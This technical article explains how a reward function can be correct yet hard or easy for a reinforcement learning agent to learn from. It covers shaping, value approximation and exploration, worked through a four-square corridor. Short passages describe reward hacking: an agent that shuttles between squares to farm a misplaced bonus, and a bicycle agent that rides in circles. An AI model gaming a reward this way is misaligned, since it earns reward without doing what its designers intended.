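# Learnability of a reward signal as distinct from its correctness

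## What it means for a reward to be correct and to be learnable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the agent or the learner, takes actions in an environment. A reward function returns a number for each step or each finished output, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. The method has produced programs that play Atari video games at an above-human level, and it is now a routine stage in training language models.

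A designer's choice of reward function can fail in two separate ways. The behaviour that earns the most reward may differ from the behaviour the designer wanted. Or the two may be the same, but the agent never finds that behaviour, or needs far more experience to find it than it would under another reward with the same best behaviour. Sutton and Barto (2018) address both problems in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that success depends on how well a reward signal frames the designer's goal and how well it assesses progress towards that goal. The practical question is whether a person who specifies a reward for an AI system should only try to match the goal, or should also make the reward as easy as possible for the agent to learn from. There is at least some reason to think that ease of learning matters, since Sutton and Barto note that when time, information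 and computing power are limited, an agent that learns a different goal can end up closer to the designer's goal than an agent that pursues it directly.

### A corridor of four squares

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

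The running example is a corridor of four squares, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a goal at one end, with a wall at the other. In each square the agent can step towards the goal or away from it, but stepping away at distance 4 hits the wall and leaves the agent in place. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step, so the reward is sparse.

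Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor, written γ and here set to 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the return is the sum of the discounted rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that walks straight to the goal from distance 4 receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Discounting gives faster routes a higher return, even though the reward function has no term for time.

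A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected return from every state. Here the optimal policy is to step towards the goal in every square. The value function V gives the expected return from a state under some policy. Its companion Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Under the optimal policy the corridor has these values:

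| Distance from goal | V | Q, step towards | Q, step away | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |

Stepping away at distance 2 earns no reward and puts the agent at distance 3, where the value is 0.81. Discounting that by one more step gives the action a value of 0.729. The action gap in the last column is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. It is smallest at the wall because a mistake there wastes one step instead of two, as it does elsewhere. A related quantity, the advantage, is Q minus V, or how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. Stepping away at distance 1 has an advantage of −0.19.

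### How a learner comes by the values

The agent starts without this table and has to estimate it, so many algorithms train a critic, a learned approximation of V or Q. Some, such as Q-learning, choose the action with the highest estimated value, which is called the greedy action. Actor–critic methods keep a separate policy and use the critic to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

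A critic could wait until the end of each episode and fit the return it observed. More often it learns by bootstrapping, which means that it fits its own later predictions. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose that every estimate in the corridor starts at 0, that η is 1, and that the agent walks from distance 4 straight to the goal again and again. The first walk changes only the estimate at distance 1, which becomes 1, because every earlier step led to a square whose estimate was still 0. On the second walk the estimate at distance 2 becomes 0.9. The third sets distance 3 to 0.81, and the fourth sets distance 4 to 0.729. Information about the goal travels back one square per walk.

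With four squares, the critic can be a table with a separate number for each. Problems of realistic size have far too many states for that, so the critic becomes a function with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, and a change made for one state alters the estimates for others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common aim, which is to minimise the average squared difference between the critic's output and the true value. The true value is unknown in practice, so the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′) takes its place. This target changes as the critic's parameters change. Theorists can guarantee convergence for tables under standard conditions, but it is harder to guarantee when the critic is a function of this kind.

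How much an error in the critic matters depends on the action gap. A greedy agent still chooses correctly as long as its estimate for each action is off by less than half the gap. That limit is 0.095 at distance 1 and about 0.036 at distance 4. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a smaller gap makes confusing two actions more likely but also makes the wrong choice less harmful. Even so, *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) concludes from its experiments that the gap plays a central role in how well greedy policies perform when the values are approximate.

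The values can also be harder or easier to learn than the behaviour they support, depending on the problem (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). In the corridor, the policy is a single instruction, "towards", while the value function takes four different values.

### Correctness

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, call a reward function correct if its optimal policy is the target policy, which is the behaviour the designer wants. If the designer wants the agent to head for the goal from every square, then the goal reward, a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives, and the goal reward with potential-based shaping are all correct. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in some function of the state. Rewards with the same optimal policies are equivalent.

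Correctness depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a similar corridor with three squares. With γ at 1, every action in every square has the value 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't distinguish between directions. With γ at 0, only the square next to the goal has an action with a nonzero value. The goal reward makes the wanted policy the only optimal one when γ is 0.9, but not when it is 0 or 1.

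It is easy to write an incorrect reward by accident. Suppose the designer tries to help the agent by adding a bonus of 0.5 each time it enters the square at distance 2. An agent that shuttles between distances 2 and 3 then collects the bonus on every other step, for a return of about 2.6, while entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The best policy under this reward therefore never enters the goal. Reward hacking means earning reward through such a flaw without the intended behaviour.

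All of this concerns the policy at the end of a successful optimisation and leaves open what an agent will have learned after a thousand steps, or a million. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner notes that two reward functions with the same set of optimal policies can lead to different distributions of learned policies, and that shaping often changes which policies an agent has reached after a fixed number of improvement steps.

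Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, made the same distinction for value functions. Their "training target" is the Q-function the critic would learn if the fitting succeeded completely. They call a target consistent if acting greedily on it gives a policy that is optimal under the environment's reward, and semi-consistent if the policy is good but not optimal. The optimal Q-function is consistent, but other targets can be too. A critic for the corridor could instead learn the values of an agent that chooses its direction by coin toss. Those values are roughly 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27, well below the optimal ones and much more steeply graded. The coin-toss values are still a consistent target in this corridor because they fall with every square of distance from the goal, so an agent that acts greedily on the matching Q-values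 walks straight to it. Van Seijen and colleagues found random-policy values semi-consistent for many navigation tasks and used such targets in a fruit-collecting task.

Two very different value functions can therefore produce the same policy, and one may be much easier to learn than the other. In their words, a target's consistency "says nothing about how easy it is to learn that target."

### Three things that "easy to learn" can mean

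Total reward collected can't be used to compare how easy different rewards are to learn from, because it depends on the rewards themselves. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, gives ten times the return for the same behaviour. Sowerby and colleagues instead count the time steps at which the agent's preferred action matches the target policy. This count can show that the agent learns faster from one correct reward than from another, but not why, and researchers use "easy" and "hard to learn" for at least three different reasons.

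Learnability depends partly on the fit between the value function and the approximator, meaning how closely a given critic can match the values from limited data. A straight line, with two parameters, reproduces the corridor's optimal state values to within 0.005. Suppose another critic must give one shared estimate to distances 1 and 2 and another to distances 3 and 4. At distance 4, it gives the same value to a step forward and a bump into the wall, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The reward is the same for both critics. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect in a chain of 50 states where always going left was optimal at every discount factor. They updated every state and action in regular sweeps, so exploration played no part. A table learned the policy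 at all discount factors. Critics whose features each covered several neighbouring states failed when the discount factor was below some threshold, which was higher for wider features. Those critics could have represented the true values exactly, so being able to represent a function does not ensure that training will find it. The shape of the reward matters too. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) reconstructs rewards from a limited set of basis patterns in a grid of four connected rooms, and reports much lower errors in the value function for rewards that vary smoothly from square to square than for noisier ones.

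Exploration is a separate obstacle, because the agent may take a long time to find an informative reward. An agent that moves at random from the wall of the corridor takes 20 steps on average to enter the goal, while the direct route takes 4. In a corridor of 60 squares the average is 3,660. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every bootstrapped target is 0, so a critic that starts at 0 has no errors to learn from, however well suited its features are. Sutton and Barto describe agents that wander aimlessly for long periods under sparse rewards, a difficulty Marvin Minsky called the "plateau problem" in 1961. A reward that is easy to find may still be incorrect. The misguided bonus at distance 2 is only 6 random steps from the wall on average, so the agent will usually reach it well before the goal.

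The remaining sense concerns the strength of the training signal in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward. Suppose that the agent at distance 1 steps towards the goal with probability p, that a single parameter (the log-odds of p) controls this probability, and that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The slope of the expected return with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p) × 0.19. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.0475. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0019, roughly 25 times smaller, although the reward and the action gap are the same. For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the slope to reward variance. This variance measures how much the scores from a reward model (a network trained on preference judgments to score outputs) differ across the outputs that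 the current policy is likely to produce. When the variance is low, learning is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the slowness does not come from unlucky sampling.

The word "learnability" also has a narrower technical use close to this last sense. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining it as the variance of a model's success on a question, p(1 − p), where p here is the chance of a right answer. A question that the model solves in four attempts out of eight scores 0.25, the maximum. A question that it fails all eight times scores 0, and under several common algorithms it then contributes nothing to the update. Failing every attempt is also a failure of exploration, since the model never produced the answer that would have earned reward.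 The three obstacles are distinct in principle, but a stalled training run may involve more than one.

### Learnability belongs to a reward and a learner together

Whether a reward function is correct depends on the environment, the discount factor and the target policy, but not on the agent that trains on it. Its learnability also depends on the agent and its starting conditions. One critic may be able to learn the same corridor values that another cannot. A starting position nearer the goal shortens the search, and a different initial policy changes the gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can teach one language model quickly and another slowly, because its scores may vary widely across the first model's likely outputs but hardly at all across the second's. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors in a reward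 speed up progress on the true objective, depending on the initial policy and the learning algorithm.

A failed training run is hard to interpret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that if researchers judge a learned reward by the policy it produces, they cannot tell a reward that misstates what users want from an optimiser that failed to maximise it. They propose comparing reward functions directly, with a distance that treats rewards as equivalent if they always induce the same optimal policy. Because this comparison does not involve an optimiser, it cannot show which of two equivalent rewards a particular agent would learn from sooner. A designer who replaces the network or the starting policy can keep an earlier finding that the reward is correct, but has to test again whether the new agent can learn from it.

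## Theory: changes to a reward that keep the best policy and alter the value function

For any correct reward, infinitely many others have the same optimal policies, so a designer can look for one that is easier to learn from. Simple arithmetic on the original reward produces such rewards, and their value functions may be very different from the original one.

### Scaling, redistribution and a wider set

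The simplest change is to multiply every reward by a positive number c. This multiplies every return, V, Q and the action gaps by c, but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

If actions have uncertain results, the designer can also move reward from one possible next state to another, provided that each action's expected reward stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution. Suppose that the corridor is slippery, so that a step towards the goal from distance 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The goal reward then averages 0.8 for that step. A reward of 0 for entering the goal and 4 for slipping has the same average (0.2 × 4 = 0.8), so it gives the same V and Q. However, its variance is 2.56 instead of 0.16, so an agent needs more samples to estimate the average. The equivalence also depends on the probability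 of slipping. If the floor dries and steps never fail, the second reward is always 0 and the agent has no reason to move.

Skalse and colleagues build on a theorem that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions produce the same ordering of all policies if and only if they differ by a combination of scaling, redistribution and potential-based shaping.

A reward can also keep the optimal policy while reordering the others, and this allows much more freedom. The designer can pick almost any value function Ψ, and any positive action gaps, and work backwards to a reward that produces them. The condition is that for every state and action

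E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

where E is the average over next states, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. This is the standard equation for optimal values with Ψ in the place of V.

For example, setting Ψ to 0 in every square of the original corridor allows a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal, −1 for each step away and −2 for bumping into the wall. Walking to the goal is still the only optimal policy, but the new reward can reverse the order of two flawed agents that start in a random square. Agent A goes the wrong way only at the wall, so it reaches the goal from the other three squares. Agent B goes the wrong way only at distance 1, so it never reaches the goal. Their average returns are 0.68 and 0 under the goal reward, but −5 and about −4.5 under the new reward, which ranks B above A even though B never reaches the goal. Training often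 stops before an agent has found the optimal policy, which is a good reason to prefer changes that keep the order of all policies.

### The shaping theorem of 1999

Researchers add shaping rewards to guide an agent before it reaches the goal, but these rewards can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (Klassen, 2016, lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

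Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. Their remedy was potential-based shaping, which for a potential Φ gives the reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that every optimal policy under R′ is optimal under R, and the reverse. The argument is short. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards add up to

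[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum has collapsed, or "telescoped", to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to nothing as T grows. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did. So for every state and action

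V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Klassen adds that these identities hold for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The action gaps do not change, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state.

Applying the theorem fixes the misguided bonus at distance 2, which taught the agent to shuttle back and forth. That square gets a potential of 0.5 and every other square gets 0. Entering the square then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45, so the bonus for each round trip sums to zero.

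The 1999 paper also proved a converse: if a shaping reward for transitions does not have the potential-based form, it changes the optimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players and gives a version of the proof that needs only three states. An agent can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or by way of state 2. Suppose the detour collects 0.2 more in discounted shaping reward than the direct route, which can't happen with a potential because both routes would collect −Φ(s₁). Now let the true reward be 0.1 for the direct move and 0 for everything else. The direct route is better by 0.1 without the shaping and worse by 0.1 with it.

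A designer therefore needs potentials to guarantee that the best policy is kept in every environment, but one who knows more about the environment has other options, such as the penalties of −1 and −2 above. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several constructions that go beyond potentials. One corrects a curiosity bonus with the agent's own value estimates, and its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

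### Constants and the end of an episode

In a task that never ends, a designer can add a constant c to every reward without changing the best policy. This raises every policy's return by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ). Gleave and colleagues note that this is a special case of shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state.

In the corridor the episode ends at the goal, so the total added reward depends on how long the agent takes. If the designer adds 0.2 to every step, an agent at distance 1 gets a return of 1.2 for entering the goal and 2 for wandering the corridor forever. Any constant above 1/9 makes wandering the better choice. A negative constant makes the agent hurry, which does harm if the episode can end another way. Suppose the wall is replaced by a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward, and the designer subtracts 1 from every step. At distance 4,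 falling through the trapdoor gives a return of −1, while walking to the goal gives about −2.7, even with the reward for arriving. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier analysis of constant shifts overlooked this problem.

If the episode stops after T steps, the telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which can change the best policy because its size depends on when and where the agent stopped. The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 in every terminal state. A constant bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a potential of −2. With the potential at 0 in the goal, the final step gives a reward of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, which is more than the 2 that the agent could get by staying. The extra reward makes up for the bonuses the agent loses by finishing.

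Training runs also tend to cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, when the agent may be in a state with any potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that this can change the optimal policy. Its own shaping method deliberately keeps nonzero potentials in terminal states, giving up the guarantee of an identical policy in the hope of speeding up learning more. Müller and Kudenko instead treat the cut-off as an ending and use a potential of 0 there too.

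### The corridor under six equivalent rewards

Instead of rewarding the goal, a designer might give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Scaling and shaping can turn the sparse, positive goal reward into this dense, negative step penalty. The designer multiplies the goal reward by 9, then shapes it with a potential of 10 in every square except the goal, where the potential is 0. An ordinary step then gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the step into the goal gives 9 + 0 − 10 = −1. The value of each square other than the goal changes from V to 9V − 10.

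The table compares these rewards with three others, which all come from the goal reward by shaping alone. Every potential is 0 at the goal.

| Reward | V at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 | Range of V | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.073 |
| Goal reward × 9 | 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.561 | 2.439 | 0.656 |
| Penalty of 1 per step | −1, −1.9, −2.71, −3.439 | 2.439 | 0.656 |
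| Potential equal to the optimal values | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Potential of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| Potential of 0.5 at distance 2 only | 1, 0.4, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.6 | 0.073 |

Multiplying the reward by 9 raises the absolute error in the critic's values that a greedy agent can tolerate at distance 4 from 0.036 to 0.33. But it also spreads the values that the critic has to fit nine times as widely. The smallest gap is 27% of the range before and after, so a critic whose errors grow in proportion to the values gains nothing from the scaling.

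Shaping changes the range of values but not the gaps between action values in each state. When the potential equals the optimal value function, Q′ is the advantage and every optimal state value is 0, so a critic that always outputs 0 is exactly right. Steps towards the goal give a reward of 0, while steps away give −0.19, −0.171, −0.154 and −0.073 at distances 1 to 4. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best action in each square is the one with the highest immediate reward.

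A rough guess at the potential works nearly as well here. The potential in the fifth row falls by 0.1 per square and removes almost nine tenths of the range. Shaping can also make the critic's task harder. The repaired bonus at distance 2 is correct, but it more than doubles the range and puts a dip in the middle of the value function. No straight line comes within 0.25 of all four shaped values, although one fits the unshaped values to within 0.005.

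### What the ideal potential costs

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which a designer rarely has. Lu and colleagues observe that nobody can compute it without a model of the environment, so the practical aim is a good approximation. Shaping with the exact optimal values makes learning trivial, but a designer who had both those values and the model could already read off the best action in every state and would not need to train an agent.

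The task determines how much of the solution a designer has to supply. Klassen describes a test from the 1999 paper that used an open grid. Each step had a penalty of 1, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The designer needs to know only where the goal is and how reliable the moves are, which is far less than knowing which move to make from every square.

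In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal may lead an agent into a dead end. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of grid navigation by agents with a limited view, compares this potential with one based on the shortest path, which a search algorithm finds from the map. The shortest-path potential is more accurate, but computing it requires finding the way to the goal first.

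The same study identifies a drawback for the critic, which has to learn V − Φ. When an agent sees only the squares around it, two places can look identical but have different potentials. The potential then supplies information that the critic lacks, but it also makes V − Φ harder to learn.

Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid, varying only the agent's initial Q-values. The agent converged quickly when these were 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or 1. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, because each one, including the best, turns out worse than its initial estimate. If it starts at −1, it may settle on the first action that turns out better than estimated, even if that action is a poor one. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora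 (2011) proved that, in simple cases, shaping a Q-learning agent has the same effect on its behaviour as adding the potential to its initial Q-values.

### Why distances between rewards ignore all this

Researchers who learn a reward from human data need to know how close it is to the true one. Gleave and colleagues' distance, which they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts each reward in a standard form:

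C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If a designer raises the potential of s, the reward for leaving s falls. The average reward over all ways of leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. Changes to the potential of s′ cancel in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, which doesn't depend on their scale, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

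In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0 between a sparse and a dense reward that differed on every transition. The six rewards in the table are also at distance 0 from each other, as long as the designer also applies the formulas to impossible moves, such as a jump from the wall to the goal. EPIC can include such moves in its averages, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) warns that the rewards assigned to these moves are often arbitrary and can distort the comparison.

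For its intended purpose, EPIC is right to ignore potentials, because shaping does not change which policies are optimal. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that is proportional to the EPIC distance between two rewards. Regret here is the return that an agent loses by following the optimal policy for one reward when the other is the true one. Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC gives no such bound once the comparison covers all policies and not just optimal ones. The alternatives they propose standardise away redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One of their standard forms shapes each reward with the values of a fixed policy. If that policy is "always step towards the goal", the standard form of the corridor's goal reward is the ideally shaped reward from the table. Before comparing rewards, the method has then already flattened the values that a critic would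 have to learn.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes shaping as a common way to accelerate training, and requires any good measure of a reward's quality to give the same score with and without shaping. This requirement is sensible for a measure of correctness, but a measure of learnability can't meet it. The goal reward and its ideally shaped version would have to score the same, even though only the goal reward leaves the agent a value function to learn.

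Even unlimited human data can leave open which of several rewards with the same optimal policy to use. As Gleave and colleagues note, many different rewards can lead to the same demonstrations. Optimal demonstrations in every state narrow the reward down only to the wide set of rewards that share an optimal policy. Preference judgments between whole episodes provide more information. The usual model assumes that people choose the episode with the higher return more reliably when the difference is large. Scaling the reward would change how often they make mistakes, so its scale can be inferred from the data. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each episode's return. If all starting states have the same potential, the difference between two returns stays the same, and people would give the same answers under the shaped and unshaped rewards. If they also compare fragments that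 start and stop anywhere, shaping changes the fragments' returns by different amounts, so the answers can differ between the two rewards. With judgments of whole episodes alone, a designer who wants the reward that is easiest to learn from has to choose it on other grounds.

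## Theory: how the reward affects learning speed and approximation error

Replacing one correct reward with another helps only if the agent then makes smaller errors or finds the goal sooner. Theorists have studied both effects, mostly for agents that store their value estimates in a table.

### What an error in the critic can cost

Suppose that no estimate in a critic for V is off by more than ε, and that a greedy agent uses the critic to look one step ahead. For each action the agent adds the reward to the discounted estimate of the next state, so its figure for the action is off by at most γε. It may overrate a poor action by that amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the action it picks is worse than the best by at most 2γε. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to

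loss ≤ 2γε + γ(2γε) + γ²(2γε) + … = 2γε/(1 − γ)

Singh and Yee published this bound in 1994. It comes to 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99.

In the corridor the bound is exact. The smallest action gap, at the wall, is 0.0729, so the agent chooses correctly everywhere as long as ε is below 0.0729/1.8 = 0.0405. If the critic has to give distances 3 and 4 one shared estimate, its best choice is 0.7695, which is 0.0405 too low for distance 3 and 0.0405 too high for distance 4. The agent then faces a tie at the wall. If it breaks the tie the wrong way, it bumps into the wall forever and loses the whole 0.729, which is 18 × 0.0405.

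Potential-based shaping does not change the gaps, so the agent can still tolerate an error of 0.0405, but shaping may change the size of the error. If a critic's worst error were always a tenth of the range of the values, it would be 0.027 under the goal reward and 0.003 under the rough potential that falls by 0.1 per square. Under the potential that is 0.5 at distance 2 and zero elsewhere, it would be 0.06, which is large enough to cause a wrong choice.

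The bound depends on the approximator's largest error in fitting the value function in any state. Deep networks have no guaranteed limit on this error. Training reduces their average squared error over the states in the data, and that average can be low even when the error is large in a state the agent rarely visits.

### Searching for a goal under two equivalent rewards

In the original corridor, an agent that moves at random takes 420 steps on average to find the goal if there are 20 squares. The search becomes far harder if every step away from the goal sends the agent back to the far end. With n squares, the agent must then choose correctly n times in a row to reach the goal, which takes a random agent 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. That is 30 steps for four squares and about 2.1 million for 20.

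A Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at 0 behaves this way under the goal reward, since it learns nothing before its first success. Results like this had led researchers to conclude that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge takes exponential time on many such problems. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task representation or the initial values is enough to avoid this. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, their 1996 journal article, describes the change to the reward, under which the agent is penalized for every action.

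With a reward of −1 per step, an action's estimated value drops to −1 or lower once the agent has tried it, while an untried action stays at 0 and so looks better. Familiar squares keep losing value until the agent goes somewhere else. In the four-square version with the long way back, and without discounting, an agent that breaks every tie in favour of going back still reaches the goal on its 16th step.

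The search can't go on for long, because the estimates start above the true values and never fall below them. Each update lowers one estimate by 1, plus or minus the difference in estimated value between the old square and the new one. Those differences largely cancel along the agent's path, so the total gap between the estimates and the true values shrinks by about 1 per step. With 20 squares, this gap starts at 630 (210 for the steps forward and 420 for the steps back). Allowing for steps that leave the agent where it is, it must reach the goal within 650 steps.

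Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* reports that the worst-case number of steps for deterministic problems with n states is proportional to n³. It also describes a problem on which any algorithm that starts without knowing the effects of its actions may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 when n is 20. No such algorithm can therefore improve on the n³ worst case over all these problems by more than a constant factor. On some of them, however, the worst case is proportional to n² for an agent that builds a map as it explores, compared with n³ for plain Q-learning.

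These results about exploration rely on storing the estimates in a table, where lowering the estimate for one action leaves the untried actions at 0. In a neural network, the same update may also lower the estimates for places the agent has never been, which would remove its incentive to go there.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The step penalty is the goal reward multiplied by 9 and shaped with a potential of 10 in every square except the goal. Wiewiora's equivalence theorem explains why that potential speeds up the search. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives only the original reward. Both go through the same experiences, and Δ stands for the total change that updates have made to a table so far. At the next step, the agents correct their estimates in proportion to these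 errors:

shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

unshaped: r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Both maxima are over the next action a′. Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, so it can move outside the maximum in the second line, which makes the two lines identical. Δ starts at zero for both agents, so by induction their values of Δ stay equal throughout training.

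The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values. These include the greedy rule and ε-greedy, which picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. The two agents therefore behave identically under these rules. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms such as Sarsa, and suggests that in a task with discrete states the designer should set the initial values instead of changing the reward.

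So an agent whose estimates start at 0 under the step penalty behaves like one whose estimates start at 10 and that receives 9 for entering the goal. No true value in the second problem is above 9, so the agent learns quickly because its starting values are optimistic. A potential that puts the initial estimates below the true values can slow learning, and Wiewiora warns that the search may then take exponential time.

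When a network rather than a table estimates the values, the designer usually can't choose the initial values freely, and later updates would change them anyway. Shaping rewards, however, arrive at every step. The critic with a shared estimate for distances 3 and 4 can't store a different potential for each. But if the designer shapes the reward with the optimal values, the immediate rewards are enough for an agent with this critic to choose correctly at the wall.

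Adding Φ(s) to a network's output as a fixed term restores the equivalence. With this term, training on the original reward produces the same errors and gradients as training on the shaped reward without it.

Potential-based shaping does not strengthen the training signal for an actor that already has an exact critic, because the potential cancels out of every advantage and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The theorems on reward variance are about the strength of that gradient.

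### An exploration measure that ignores potentials

Many deep reinforcement learning systems explore by ε-greedy or something equally simple. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, set out to explain when this works. They define a "myopic exploration gap" for each value function an agent might hold. In a table, it is the largest value, over all alternative policies π′, of

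α = (V^π′ − V^π)/√c

Here π is the agent's current greedy policy, and both values are for the starting state. c must be at least 1 and large enough that neither π nor π′ visits any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if a clearly better policy is close to what the agent already does. The number of episodes that an agent may spend on poor policies grows in proportion to 1/α², times terms for episode length and the complexity of the value functions.

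In the original corridor, with four-step episodes, no discounting and ε at 0.1, an agent whose greedy choice is always to step away from the goal steps towards it with probability 0.05. It takes all four steps towards the goal with probability 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Only this straight walk earns any reward, so c is 160,000, α is 1/400, and 1/α² is also 160,000.

Dann and colleagues apply the measure to three rewards for a 13-step walk through a grid, all with the same optimal policy. The first gives a reward only at the goal. The second adds small rewards every few steps along the shortest route. With four possible moves, ε at 0.1 and a small reward every three steps, their formulas put 1/α² at roughly 3 × 10²¹ for the first and at no more than about 4 × 10⁷ for the second. In the third, the small rewards lead into a corner. An agent that has learned to collect them all does as badly on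 the measure as it would under the goal-only reward, even though heading for the goal is still optimal. A dense reward with the right optimum can therefore be almost useless to an agent that explores this way.

The helpful crumbs change the returns of policies that never reach the goal. Potential-based shaping can't change any policy's return here, because the definition Dann and colleagues use for fixed-length episodes sets the potential to 0 at the start and end. In the tabular case, α depends only on returns and on how often policies visit each state, so shaping leaves it unchanged.

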